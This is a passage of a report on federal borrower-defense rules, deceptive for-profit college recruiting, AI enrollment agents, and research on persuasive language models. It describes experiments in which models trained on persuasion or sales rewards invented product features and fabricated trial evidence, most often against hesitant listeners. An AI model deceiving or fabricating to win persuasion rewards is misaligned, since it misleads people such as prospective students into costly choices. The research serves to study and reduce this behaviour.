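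Each of the last three rules requires the claim to be more likely true than not. They differ most in how they treat the school's state of mind. For example, Jessica Ohland's Ashford recruiter promised that more of her credits would transfer than actually did. Under the 2016 rule, she would need to show that the promise was false and that she reasonably relied on it to her detriment. Under the 2019 rule, she would also need to show that the school knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that she lost money as a result. She might be able to show this, because the recruiter had no basis for the promise. A student with the same debt whose recruiter read a wrong figure from an official handout would have a much harder time.

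The 2019 rule also ended group claims for the loans it covers. It lets the school and the borrower answer each other's evidence and sets a three-year limit on raising the defense when the government tries to collect.

Career colleges object to paying for unintended errors, and making a college repay an entire loan over one honest mistake does seem harsh. But if the college doesn't pay, the student has to, even though the student was no more at fault and had less chance to catch the error.

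### Six recruitment tactics

The 2022 rule would have let borrowers base a claim on aggressive and deceptive recruitment, some forms of which involve no false statement. The eCFR lists six tactics:

1. Demanding or pressing for an immediate decision about enrolling or borrowing, including by falsely claiming that the student would lose the chance to attend.
2. Taking unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of knowledge or experience of colleges, programs or financial aid to pressure them into enrolling or borrowing.
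3. Discouraging a person from consulting an adviser, a relative or anyone else before deciding.
4. Obtaining contact details through websites or other means that falsely offer help with government benefits, falsely advertise jobs, or show false rankings of the school.
5. Using threatening or abusive language or behavior.
6. Repeatedly contacting a person, unasked, to enroll or re-enroll them after they have told the school to stop.

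The list also covers lead generators that a college hires, so the fake job sites in the Career Education case would fit the fourth item almost exactly.

While drafting the rule, the U.S. Department of Education also circulated a proposal to presume that a student reasonably relied on anyone whose title, such as "academic advisor," implied they were acting in the student's interest. The final list of tactics does not mention titles. The proposal referred to a "recruiting individual," so it might not have covered software that introduces itself as an advisor, though the same reasoning would apply to it.

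The department cannot currently cancel a loan based on these tactics, because Congress has delayed that part of the 2022 rule. The 2025 law left unsettled whether the department can still use the list to restrict a college's access to federal aid.

### Which rules apply now

The 2022 rule was in effect for about a month before an appeals court suspended it in August 2023. In April 2024 the Fifth Circuit blocked it nationwide while the case continued. The court read the 1993 law as allowing the department to specify which misconduct counts as a defense, but probably not to judge borrowers' claims itself, let alone in groups. It called the rule "almost certainly unlawful," Newsday (2024) reported.

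In January 2025, ten days before the presidency changed hands, the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision. The Trump administration told the Court in May that it would keep defending the Biden administration's 2022 rule, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group whose lawyers were challenging the 2019 rule. Congress then made the case less urgent with the budget law of July 4, 2025, which suspended the 2022 rule for loans first made before July 2035 and "restored and revived" the 2019 rule as it stood in July 2020. The parties asked the Court to drop the case, and it did.

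The revived rule is now difficult to challenge. In *NYLAG v. McMahon* (2026), the Second Circuit ended a suit by a New York legal aid group that called the rule arbitrary. The court held that Congress had made the rule part of a statute, so judges could no longer review it as an agency decision. This ruling does not bind other courts, and the trade association Career Colleges and Schools of Texas (2026) is asking a Texas court to strike down the 2019 and 2022 rules. The law firm Thompson Coburn thinks the Texas court is unlikely to disagree with the Second Circuit (*Higher Education Litigation Summary*, 2026).

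In March 2026 the department announced that it had resumed deciding claims under the older rules. *Borrower Defense to Repayment*, by the lawyers Whittaker, Gray and Michiels (2026), reports that the notices it was sending to schools concerned applications filed since November 16, 2022. Some borrowers had therefore waited more than three years for the department to notify their school, the second of the five steps. For loans made since July 2020, the department had not yet said when it would begin notifying schools of claims.

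### The Sweet settlement

Delay also led to the largest set of cancellations. In 2019 borrowers sued the department for failing to process their applications. In the 2022 settlement, known as *Sweet* after the lead plaintiff, the department agreed to cancel about $6 billion owed by roughly 200,000 applicants who had attended one of just over 150 listed schools. Another 64,000 applicants from other schools would get a decision on the merits, Turner (2022) reported for NPR.

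More than 250,000 people applied after the parties signed the settlement but before the judge approved it. The department promised to decide their claims by January 28, 2026, or cancel their loans in full. It decided about 60,000 in time. When it asked for another 18 months, the judge called the request "totally unacceptable" and gave it until April 15 to decide claims from people who had not attended a listed school. An appeals court rejected the department's last challenge on July 17. The borrowers' lawyer, quoted in NPR's *450K borrowers say they were ripped off*, says the settlement has now benefited more than 450,000 people by over $23 billion.

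This figure includes loans that the department cancelled without proof of deception. It picked the listed schools because it thought they had probably committed substantial misconduct, and it cancelled many of the later applicants' loans because it missed a deadline. Jessica Feindt of Michigan said that a University of Phoenix recruiter had repeatedly misled her, including by telling her that graduate programs in the state would accept her degree. She applied for cancellation in 2022, and the department cancelled her debt in July 2026, probably without deciding whether her account was true.

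Waiting for relief also harmed borrowers. The Preamble's *Why Student Borrowers Waited Years for Debt Relief* described a woman whose balance grew from about $250,000 to nearly $400,000 after she applied.

### Corinthian, ITT, DeVry and Phoenix

The House committee counted $17.69 billion in group cancellations from 2021 to 2024. Of that, Corinthian accounted for $5.8 billion in 2022, and ITT Technical Institute, another large for-profit chain, accounted for $3.9 billion the same year.

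DeVry University told prospective students that 90 percent of its graduates found jobs in their field within six months, and that its graduates earned 15 percent more than graduates of other colleges. The FTC sued in 2016, alleging that DeVry could not support either claim, and DeVry settled for $100 million. Chopra noted that the FTC had charged DeVry's then-parent company with similar conduct four decades earlier. In 2022 the Education Department told DeVry that it would seek more than $23 million from the university for the cancelled loans of 649 borrowers, or about $35,000 each. DeVry sued, arguing that the department had denied it due process, and in June 2023 it asked a judge to block the collection, according to Higher Ed Dive.

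The University of Phoenix's "Let's Get to Work" campaign promised students a fast track to jobs at "partner" companies such as Microsoft and Twitter. The FTC alleged that these partnerships did not exist and that top executives had ignored a senior manager's warning. In 2019 Phoenix agreed to pay $50 million and stop collecting some unpaid tuition. The agreement did not cancel federal loans, on which former Phoenix students owed nearly $36 billion in 2014. Even if only a small share of that debt came from people who enrolled because of the campaign, the settlement could not have fully compensated them. FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra told them to consider applying for borrower defense.

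### Ashford's loans and the bill for its buyer

Ashford shows how much the choice between individual and group claims matters. In August 2023 the department cancelled $72 million in loans for more than 2,300 people who had enrolled there between March 2009 and April 2020 and applied for relief. The department relied on evidence from California's trial, according to its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Approves $72 Million in Borrower Defense Discharges* (U.S. Department of Education, 2023).

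In January 2025 the department extended the cancellation to everyone who had borrowed to attend in those years, covering 261,000 people and $4.5 billion, Higher Ed Dive reported. The first group was less than 1 percent of those borrowers. Others may have applied and failed, or received relief through *Sweet*. The department's figures on how many students finished are hard to reconcile. In 2023 it wrote that 25 percent graduated within eight years, but in 2025 its top higher education official said that 90 percent never graduated.

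The University of Arizona announced in August 2020, three years into California's lawsuit, that an affiliated foundation would take over Ashford, and the university became the direct owner in June 2023. That summer, a senior department official said the department would seek to recover the first $72 million in cancelled loans from "the current owner, as well as anything we can get out of Zovio." The official explained that a buyer accepts the liabilities of the school it acquires, and Arizona had signed a contract making it jointly responsible for the online college's federal aid debts.

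The university answered that it "had no relationship with Ashford or Zovio" when the misconduct happened. That is true but doesn't help it much, because if a sale wiped out these debts, the owners of any school under investigation could sell it and leave taxpayers with the bill. Arizona also knew about the lawsuit when it made the deal. The result is still uncomfortable, because a public university would have to pay while the people who ran the sales floor kept their earnings. The department did propose barring Zovio's founder, Andrew Clark, for at least three years from running any institution that takes federal student aid.

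By January 2025 the attempt to collect from Arizona appeared to have stalled, and the incoming administration seemed unlikely to revive it, according to ABC News' *Biden administration cancels loans for 260,000 former Ashford University students*.

### Can the department cancel loans in groups?

The House committee's main objection is that the 1993 law refers to what "a borrower" may assert as a defense and never mentions groups. The committee also says that under the 1994 rule a borrower raised the defense when the government tried to collect, while the later rules let anyone with a loan bring it as a claim.

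The committee also accuses the department of getting around its own rules. The department approved the group cancellations under a separate power to settle, or "compromise," debts. The committee argues that this power covers an older loan program, not the direct federal loans that most of these students had. It quotes an October 2021 email in which a senior official confirmed the department would refund payments on approved claims even when a time limit had passed.

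Before the case ended, the government told the Supreme Court that the Fifth Circuit was wrong to say the law rules out group decisions, and that the department had let borrowers bring their claims directly to it for decades. It also argued that it needed a faster process because claims had soared in 2015, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

The words "a borrower" seem a weak reason to rule out group claims, since laws often use the singular for rules that apply to many people. The complaint about time limits is stronger, because the department wrote those limits itself. Courts are unlikely to settle the question for newer loans soon, because the revived 2019 rule allows only individual claims.

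Leaving the law aside, group cancellation makes the most sense when every borrower received the same false claim, such as an advertised job-placement rate. Ashford's recruiters made different claims to different people, and many of the 261,000 borrowers may have heard nothing misleading, so the committee has a point in asking for individual proof. But only a tiny fraction of the people Ashford misled had applied individually.

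### What would change with an AI agent

If an enrollment agent texts an applicant a false statement, the department can use the message to establish most of who said what and when. The text may also help show reliance. If a woman asks whether a degree qualifies her for a nursing license, gets a false yes, and signs up ten minutes later, the reason she enrolled is fairly clear.

The student needs to have the messages, though. Under the older rules, the department draws no conclusion from a college's failure to respond and lets the college decide how long to keep records. A college with a damaging transcript can therefore ignore the notice. It would help if colleges had to email each applicant a copy of the conversation when it ended, because she would have the evidence even if she changed phones or the college deleted its files.

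Transcripts could also resolve much of the argument about groups. If an agent gave 5,000 people the same wrong answer about nursing licenses, a search would find all of them, and the department could cancel their loans without including people who hadn't heard the false statement. Under the 2019 rule, however, each of the 5,000 would have to apply separately. Most would probably never do so, and some might not realize the answer was wrong until they were refused a license.

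The 2019 rule creates another problem for these students because it requires a knowing or reckless falsehood. If a college's language model invents a job-placement rate, the college can say that it gave the model accurate documents and didn't know about the invention, an excuse that would fail under the FTC's test. Congress applied the rule to loans first made before July 2035, so it will cover nearly everyone whom an AI agent recruits for years to come.

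A borrower could answer that it is reckless to let a model quote figures to applicants without checking them. This argument is much stronger if the college had already seen the error, in an audit or a complaint, and left the agent running. Ashford's scorecards would have been good evidence that a college had seen its errors. But the rule could also give colleges a reason to audit less, so that they have fewer errors to explain. The department should treat a failure to check as recklessness, since software makes checking easy, but nobody knows yet whether it will.

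Borrower defense is a stronger deterrent on paper than in practice. The $4.5 billion in cancelled Ashford loans comes to about $3,600 for each of the 1.24 million misleading calls that the state estimated, compared with $18 per call for the court's fine. But the company never had to pay the $4.5 billion, and the loans were cancelled almost 16 years after the earliest of those calls. An executive who chooses an agent that enrolls more people over a more careful one will see the extra tuition within months. Any bill for cancelled loans may arrive after that executive has left and the college has changed owners.

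With a complete set of transcripts, a university thinking of buying an online college could search the agent's messages for false statements about licenses, credits and prices, count the students who borrowed after receiving them, and estimate how much it might owe if their loans were cancelled. It could then pay less for the college or decide not to buy it, so the sellers might bear part of that cost while they still had the money.

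## AI enrollment agents in use and their effect on people's choices

Universities and their contractors already use AI enrollment agents to phone and text prospective students. Most public information about these agents comes from the universities that use them and the companies that sell them. It describes what the agents do reasonably well, but it is poor evidence of how effective they are.

### Four agents at work

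Western Governors University, a large online university, is adopting agents that act on their own from a person's first inquiry through enrollment, though part of this is still a "future vision," according to EDUCAUSE's *Conversational AI* (2026), a summary of a conference session. The university's job advertisement *AI Enrollment Operations Specialist* gives more detail about a project called the AI Enrollment Advisor, which may not be the same software.

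CollegeVine, a college admissions company, sells a voice agent that it calls an "AI recruiter." Boyd's *CollegeVine's new AI tool shows the future of college admissions* describes the agent's early use at Knox College in Illinois and Belmont University in Nashville. Boundless Learning, a contractor that finds and enrolls students for several universities, uses an agent named Lisa to phone people who once showed interest. Lisa's maker, Observe.AI, published the customer story *Boundless Learning expands learner access with proactive AI outreach* (2026). The American Public University System (APUS) is trying out agents on a similar group and reports early results in *Re-engaging old leads with intelligent voice agents* (2026).

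| | What the agent works from | What it does alone | When a person takes over | What its owner or user tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Governors | Program details, policies and prepared conversation flows | Answers questions about eligibility, transcripts and aid deadlines | Complex cases | Performance, capacity and "enrollment impact" |
| CollegeVine | College websites, marketing materials, and interviews with staff, faculty and students | Calls and writes to prospects and answers their questions | When it lacks an answer, and once someone inquires or applies | At Belmont, how many people it brought in and how many of them enrolled |
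| Boundless Learning | Required disclosures and, at first, a tight script | Calls people, asks about their plans and books appointments | Talk of programs, career goals or entry requirements | Disclosures, handoffs and the quality of contact records |
| APUS | Lists of people who went quiet, such as those who missed their start date | Phones them | When it transfers the call to admissions | Mainly the share of people transferred |

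Only Western Governors mentions testing the agent's answers against its program data. APUS tracks a compliance rate as a secondary measure, which covers the federal law on telemarketing calls and the university's own standards, and those may include accuracy. An agent could still do well on the main measure by telling people their old credits would transfer, even if that were false.

The way Belmont judges its agent creates an incentive that the ban on paying for enrollments may not cover. Lindsey Hurst, who runs Belmont's enrollment marketing, told Boyd that she would look at how many of the agent's contacts paid a deposit and enrolled before deciding whether to renew the contract.

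CollegeVine's interviews pose a more unusual risk. They let the agent answer questions that no brochure covers, such as whether the dining halls are good. Knox also planned to have the agent train with all its admissions counselors. If one of them habitually exaggerates how much aid students get, the agent could learn to do the same, much as an agent trained on past sales calls could.

According to CollegeVine, an agent that hasn't had training on a topic tells the student that it will check with the college's staff, then follows up and stores their answer. This procedure is sensible, but it works only if the agent recognizes the gap in its training. CollegeVine's co-founder Vinay Bhaskara told Boyd that the agent can answer roughly 98 percent of students' questions. That figure comes from the vendor and counts answers whether or not they are correct, so an agent that answered every question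 would score 100 percent even if some answers were wrong.

Boundless reports that its AI caller, Lisa, gives required disclosures more reliably than human callers. Every call must include a notice about recording, an explanation of Boundless's role and a statement that the caller is an AI. Crystal Michaelson, who manages quality at Boundless, said that staff need daily reminders to give these statements, while Lisa gives them by default. The claimed "100% accuracy on compliance and disclosures" is plausible for fixed sentences like these, but it is not evidence that Lisa is accurate in the rest of the call, which has become harder to control. Boundless started Lisa on a tight script and then loosened it, because the conversations got better "the more freedom we allowed the AI." The looser script is further from the pre-approved replies that kept Aktify's software from inventing anything.

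Boundless also found that people explained their situations more openly to Lisa than to its staff. Nathan Ament, Knox's head of enrollment, noticed something similar in demonstrations and thought students were less afraid of saying something wrong to a machine. Both accounts are anecdotes from satisfied customers. If they are right, an embarrassed applicant may feel able to ask whether she can afford the degree, but she may also reveal the kind of personal detail that, according to Aidan Peters, recruiters at Colorado Technical University (CTU) kept on file and used to shame people who hesitated.

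### Claims about results

APUS has published the most informative figures, partly because they are mixed. In April 2026 its agents transferred 7.7 percent of people to admissions, compared with 5.5 percent for its human call center. In May the agents transferred 5.3 percent and the call center again transferred 5.5 percent. The April and May groups differed in size (5,661 and 3,672 people) and in makeup. The April group included people the university had never admitted, while the May group consisted of admitted military applicants and people who had missed a start date. APUS does not say it assigned people to the agents or the call center at random. These two months of figures can't show which is better at getting transfers, let alone which gives people a more accurate picture of the university.

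Other reported results are harder to interpret. Salesforce's *DeVry supports students from course enrollment to completion with Agentforce* advertises a 2.27-percentage-point rise in the share of new DeVry University students who finished orientation. The company gives no comparison group, so something else DeVry did that year could have caused the rise. In EDMO's *Using AI to transform university admissions processes* (2025), an article paid for by a company that sells such software, a National University executive reported "improvement in conversion" (turning prospects into students) but gave no number.

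None of these accounts describes an agent deceiving a student, but this is weak reassurance. Vendors have no reason to advertise such a case, and a college that doesn't check its agent's answers may not know about one. The strongest evidence of deceptive recruiting still involves human recruiters. Among the cases examined so far, the FTC's complaint against Career Step comes closest to documenting deception by an agent, but it attributes no specific false statement to the texting software.

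### What Perdoceo told its investors

Perdoceo, which owns CTU, has been adding AI to its recruiting while it fights Peters's lawsuit. On its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, Perdoceo (2025) told investors that it was integrating AI to help find and engage people it thought likely to succeed at its schools. In May 2026, the chief executive, Todd Nelson, said the company was using generative AI selectively (*PRDO Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). In August, Perdoceo (2026) repeated this, and the chief financial officer, Ashish Ghia, added that the company was refining its use of AI at CTU "to more effectively recruit and engage with prospective students."

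These statements do not make clear whether the AI talks to anyone. "Identify" could mean choosing who sees an advertisement, and "engage" could mean anything from drafting emails to running an enrollment agent.

The stated aim is good, because software that steered the company away from people who were bound to fail would address one of Peters's worst allegations, that CTU twice enrolled a woman who could not read. But Perdoceo did not define success. A model that predicts who will graduate would pick different people from one that predicts who will stay past the refund deadline, and an executive could describe both in the same words. Publishing graduation rates for the students the AI selected would show which kind of model the company uses.

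Nelson also said that prospective students increasingly research colleges with AI-powered search and Perdoceo was updating its content to suit those tools. Someone who asks a general chatbot for an independent opinion of CTU may therefore get an answer based partly on Perdoceo's marketing.

### Georgia State's texting assistant

The best evidence that this kind of software can help students comes from Georgia State University in Atlanta. Every summer, some students who have committed to a college fail to enroll, often because they got stuck on paperwork. Researchers call this summer melt, and at Georgia State it had affected as many as 18 percent of committed students.

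In 2016 the university hired a company named AdmitHub to build Pounce, a texting assistant named after the university's mascot. According to *Conditions under which college students can be responsive to nudging* (Page, Lee and Gehlbach, 2020), Pounce reminded students about unfinished tasks, such as sending in a transcript, and guided them through the steps. It answered questions from a store of prepared information. When it could not match a question with enough confidence, it emailed a staff member, whose answer went to the student and into the store.

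Georgia State tested Pounce on 7,489 admitted students. It randomly chose half of them to receive the texts from April to August, and the other half got only the university's usual messages. Only 1,948 of the students had already committed to Georgia State, and the researchers analyzed them separately:

| | Enrolled without Pounce | Effect of Pounce |
|---|---|---|
| Already committed | 84.6% | +3.3 percentage points |
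| Not committed | 24.9% | +0.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

Among committed students, 15.4 percent of those without Pounce failed to enroll. Pounce raised enrollment by 3.3 percentage points, which cut that failure rate by about a fifth. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 6.4 points. If it holds for an entering class of 3,500, about 116 more students would enroll, and about 70 of them would otherwise not have gone to any college that fall. The software costs at most $15 per student.

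Pounce helped people who had already chosen Georgia State follow through and enroll, but it had almost no effect on people who hadn't chosen it. Many in the second group had probably picked another college already, and the texts stopped once a student reported this, so the trial was a weak test of whether texts can persuade undecided students.

Georgia State stood to gain tuition from every additional student, as any college does, but false statements from Pounce would not have helped the university enroll them. If Pounce had told a student that her immunization form was in when it wasn't, she would have been unable to register. This is the main difference between Pounce's work and selling, where a false statement can be very useful to a recruiter trying to change someone's mind.

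A later experiment at Georgia State found a similar limit. During the 2018–19 academic year, the university used Pounce with students already enrolled. Page and colleagues found that the texts worked best on urgent administrative tasks, such as clearing an unpaid bill that blocked registration. They had little or no effect on whether students met with an advisor or went to career events. By the end of the year, students who were sent the texts were about three percentage points more likely to have registered for the following fall, but their grades and credits had not changed significantly.

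The trials also showed an effect on borrowing. Committed students who got Pounce's texts in 2016 were 5.5 percentage points more likely to accept a loan. Nurshatayeva, Page and colleagues tested a similar assistant on 4,442 students at East Carolina University (*Proactive student support using artificially intelligent conversational chatbots*, 2020). They found that it raised loan acceptance by four points overall and by eight among students who were the first in their family to attend college. It raised enrollment by three points among these first-generation students, though few students of any kind were dropping out over the summer to begin with.

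Whether the assistant helps students depends heavily on the college using it. For a student who has chosen a solid public university, help with the loan forms may make the first year affordable. At Ashford, where about a quarter of students graduated, accurate reminders about the same forms would have put more people into debt for a degree they never got.

### How persuasive is conversational AI?

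Researchers have also tested AI on people who had not made up their minds. The experiment closest to recruiting is in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Participants took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader chatted with them in real time and argued for an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persuader was either a human with an incentive to succeed or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

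Claude persuaded more quiz takers than the humans did, toward both right and wrong answers, and their accuracy rose or fell accordingly. The models expressed more conviction than the humans, which the researchers suspect explains the advantage. That explanation is worrying for anyone who deploys an enrollment agent, because Ashford's recruiters often misled people by sounding certain about aid or credits.

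Personal information may also make an AI agent more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), people debated either another person or a language model, and in some debates one side received basic demographic facts about the other. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, GPT-4 with such information beat its human opponents in 64.4 percent of the debates in which the two were not equally persuasive, compared with the 50 percent expected if the sides were evenly matched. An enrollment agent that had texted with someone for three weeks would have much more information about them than basic demographics.

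However, the survey also covers a comparison of 24 models in which messages written by the most advanced ones were not significantly more persuasive than messages written by people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled the available studies and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Results varied a lot from study to study. Back-and-forth conversations seemed to persuade better than single messages, and effects were stronger for health topics than for politics, but there were too few studies to be confident about either factor.

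The tested models seem to have been about as persuasive as people on average and more persuasive in some conversations. An agent that only matched a human recruiter could still be worth buying, because it could talk to many more people. Bhaskara describes small colleges with 50,000 names on file and five or six people to contact them. If an agent talked to everyone on such a list and 1 in 500 enrolled who otherwise wouldn't have, the college would gain 100 students. If each paid $50,000 for a degree, that would bring in $5 million in tuition. By comparison, CollegeVine's prices start in the high five figures.

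#### Does persuading people require misleading them?

An AI system does not have to be less accurate to be more persuasive. The survey describes a system that people rated as more persuasive than the models it was compared with, even though it made fewer incorrect statements. In the quiz experiment, Claude also did better than the humans when arguing for the truth.

Whether honesty makes an agent less persuasive depends mostly on the facts it has to report. If a program is cheap and its graduates find work, the agent can be both accurate and persuasive. But the home health aide whose state does not accept the nursing program will probably leave if she gets an honest answer. A college that checks only average accuracy could miss wrong answers in cases like hers, because most questions are about deadlines and parking, where the truth does not deter students. An agent could have an excellent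 accuracy score even if most of its errors occur when a true answer would lead the student to leave.

### From a quiz answer to a $50,000 degree

A wrong answer in an online quiz matters little, and the quiz taker has only minutes to think. Someone considering a degree can take weeks, talk to relatives and compare colleges. The debates changed opinions, which are easier to change than a plan for the next four years. These experiments therefore don't show that an agent could persuade someone with no interest in college to enroll, and Pounce's failure to influence uncommitted students is some evidence against it.

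But enrolling consists largely of separate tasks with deadlines, and Georgia State's experiments suggest that messages work best for such tasks. In the one-call enrollments that Peters describes, an applicant would also have had little more time to think than someone taking a quiz.

The quiz results probably apply best to narrow questions of fact. Like a quiz taker, an applicant who asks whether her state will accept a teaching degree doesn't know the answer, can't easily check it, and is talking to something that sounds sure. If her choice depends on that one fact, the agent doesn't need to persuade her of anything else. Alison Tomko was in this position when she asked her Ashford recruiter about teaching in Pennsylvania.

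Two other findings pull in opposite directions. Claude's influence faded over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not, so an agent that texts someone for weeks may lose its edge. On the other hand, the experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. Newer models may well be more persuasive. (Labeling an argument as written by AI generally made people rate it as less persuasive, which matters for laws that require agents to identify themselves.)

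A much better test would follow real applicants. APUS already has AI agents and humans calling similar people, so it could assign applicants to them at random and, a week after each call, ask what the person thinks the degree will cost and whether it will qualify them for the job they want. Comparing those answers with the facts would show whether the AI agents or the humans left people with more false beliefs.

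## Experiments in which language models are rewarded for selling

The quiz and debate experiments used general-purpose models without further training. A college that wants more enrollments could train its agent with a reward based only on enrollments. Two research teams have trained small language models in roughly this way, one to write product pitches and the other to win arguments. Both teams reported more false claims after training, with a slight increase in the pitches and a large one in the arguments.

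### Product pitches and twenty simulated buyers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model the Amazon description of an electronic product and told it to write a one-paragraph pitch encouraging customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description."

Another language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the customers by playing 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each of 1,024 products, the model being trained wrote two pitches, and every customer chose one and explained why.

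El and Zou then tried two ways of training the model on these choices, neither of which checked whether a pitch was true. Rejection fine-tuning, a simple form of outcome reward, discarded the less popular pitch and trained the model to write more like the popular one. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict what each buyer would say about the two pitches. They hoped this would teach the model which parts of a pitch had worked.

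The researchers tested the models on another 1,024 products by having the simulated buyers choose between pitches from the trained and untrained versions of each model. They used GPT-4o to flag pitches that misrepresented the product.

| Model and training method | Contests won against the untrained version | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
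| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers appear to come from different rows of the table. Llama's win rate was 6.3 points above 50 percent after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The 14 percent rise came with text feedback, which gained Llama 5.9 points. "Sales" is also a generous term, because each buyer had to choose one of two pitches, so a better pitch could take a sale from the other but could not create a new one.

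The 14 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, and even that is doubtful. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times. In two rounds, it flagged exactly the same share of pitches as misleading for the trained and untrained versions. The whole rise comes from the other round, in which it flagged unusually few of the untrained version's pitches.

Qwen's increase in misleading pitches under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 to 15, is more convincing because it appeared in all three rounds. But that version of Qwen won only 50.1 percent of its contests, so it sold no better. The model that clearly sold better in this experiment was hardly more misleading.

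El and Zou found stronger evidence when they repeated the work with buyers described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. Llama trained with text feedback won 57.1 percent of these contests, and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent (from about 25 pitches to 37). The rate was higher in every round of judging. The other three combinations of model and method showed much smaller increases.

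In a pitch for a watch case, the untrained model did not mention the case's material. After training with text feedback, the model advertised its "soft and flexible silicone material," although the product description never mentioned silicone. An enrollment agent could similarly invent a claim that a program is "fully accredited."

El and Zou also tested the trained model's pitches on people. They recruited 40 participants, dropped two who failed attention checks, and showed the others 49 pairs of pitches written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to the simulated buyers' 55.9 percent. The result is less certain than the statistical test suggests, because the test treats all 925 choices as independent although only 38 people made them.

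The false claims can't explain much of this preference. If 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches were misleading, about one of the 49 that people read would have been misleading. Nearly all the improvement must have come from something else, such as better writing. This is mildly good news for colleges, because it suggests an agent can become more persuasive without saying much that is false.

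### A courtroom game with far more fabrication

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They built a game from 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model plays the prosecutor and has three rounds to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor receives a numbered list of all the evidence, so a fabrication is fairly easy to identify.

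After each round, the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward for the whole game is

r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1 × f

Here μ₀ is the juror's belief before the game, μ₃ is the belief after the third round, and f is a score for correct formatting. A prosecutor who moves the juror from 0.10 to 0.90 earns 0.80 plus the small formatting bonus. The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present," but the reward did not depend on honesty.

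Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model played many games, and the training made arguments that scored well more likely in later games. Another model then checked the arguments for 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers classed 31 of these as acceptable, such as logical appeals and expert endorsements, and 11 as misaligned. Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts, and seven coerce the listener, for example by making threats or dictating what to believe.

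Their list of acceptable strategies is lenient by the standards of recruiting, since it includes time pressure, scarcity, and appeals to guilt and fear. Telling the home health aide to sign before midnight would have counted as acceptable, although the federal recruitment rule of 2022 forbids such pressure.

Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. Before training, the smaller model raised a stubborn juror's probability of guilt from 10 percent by an average of 49 percentage points, and the larger model raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96 percent. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than a quarter, and fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. In a trial over a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, one trained model cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence,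 and the collection of trials ends in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

Jurors who were harder to persuade heard more fabrications. After training against a neutral juror, who started at 50 percent, the smaller model fabricated something in 73 percent of its games. Against the stubborn juror, it did so in nearly all of them, probably because the model can gain more by inventing evidence when the real evidence isn't enough. An enrollment agent trained this way might make false claims most often to the applicants who hesitate most, including those who have correctly noticed that the program is wrong for them.

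Wei and colleagues also had the courtroom-trained models play a seller persuading a buyer to view a house with up to five known features, such as a garage or a quiet location. Neither model had practiced this task, but both made substantially more false claims than before their courtroom training, and the larger model's count more than doubled. The same happened when they played nutritionists advising patients.

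To see why the reward favored fabrication, the researchers compared 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case and the model's instructions. False information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with a conviction, but several honest strategies, including logical appeals, were also associated with success. Training rewarded any strategy that persuaded the juror, so it gave the model no incentive to choose honest ones.

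The effect was probably larger than in El and Zou's experiment partly because the juror had been told that the prosecutor might reveal only some of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was always true. An invented video therefore counted as a real one. An applicant who trusts a college's official messages is in a similar position, though she can search the web or call the state licensing board.

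### Lying or honest error?

A model that invents evidence might not notice that the evidence isn't on the list, or it might have enough information to know better. To try to tell these apart, Wei and colleagues collected 100 invented claims from each model at each of three stages: before training, halfway through and at the end. They then asked versions of the model from all three stages whether each claim was true, once as a plain question about the case and once during the game, when a judge interrupted the prosecutor and required a truthful answer.

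The models identified some of their fabrications as false but accepted others as true, so the researchers concluded that the models were both lying and making honest mistakes. Fabrications from later in training were easier to identify, probably because they were more blatant. But when shown the same claims, the more heavily trained versions were worse at identifying the false ones. All versions also made more mistakes when they answered as the prosecutor. Training for persuasion seems to have made the models more careless with facts and less able to distinguish true claims from their own fabrications.

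The test shows only what a model answers when asked, which may differ from what influenced it while it was writing. A model that correctly rejects a claim when questioned may never have checked that claim while writing the argument.

The distinction matters legally mainly under the 2019 borrower-defense rule, and even there a claim depends on what the college knew, not on what happened inside the model. If a college trained its agent purely on enrollments after seeing these results, a borrower would have a stronger argument that the college had been reckless.

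### Four attempts to reduce the false claims

Wei and colleagues tested several remedies against the stubborn juror. The percentages below refer to the number of different misaligned strategies per game, and the ranges cover the two models.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Instructions that define every permitted and forbidden strategy | 6 to 14 percent fewer before training, but the benefit faded as training went on |
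| The same instructions, plus practice on 614 honest arguments | 16 to 45 percent fewer before training, with much of the benefit again lost |
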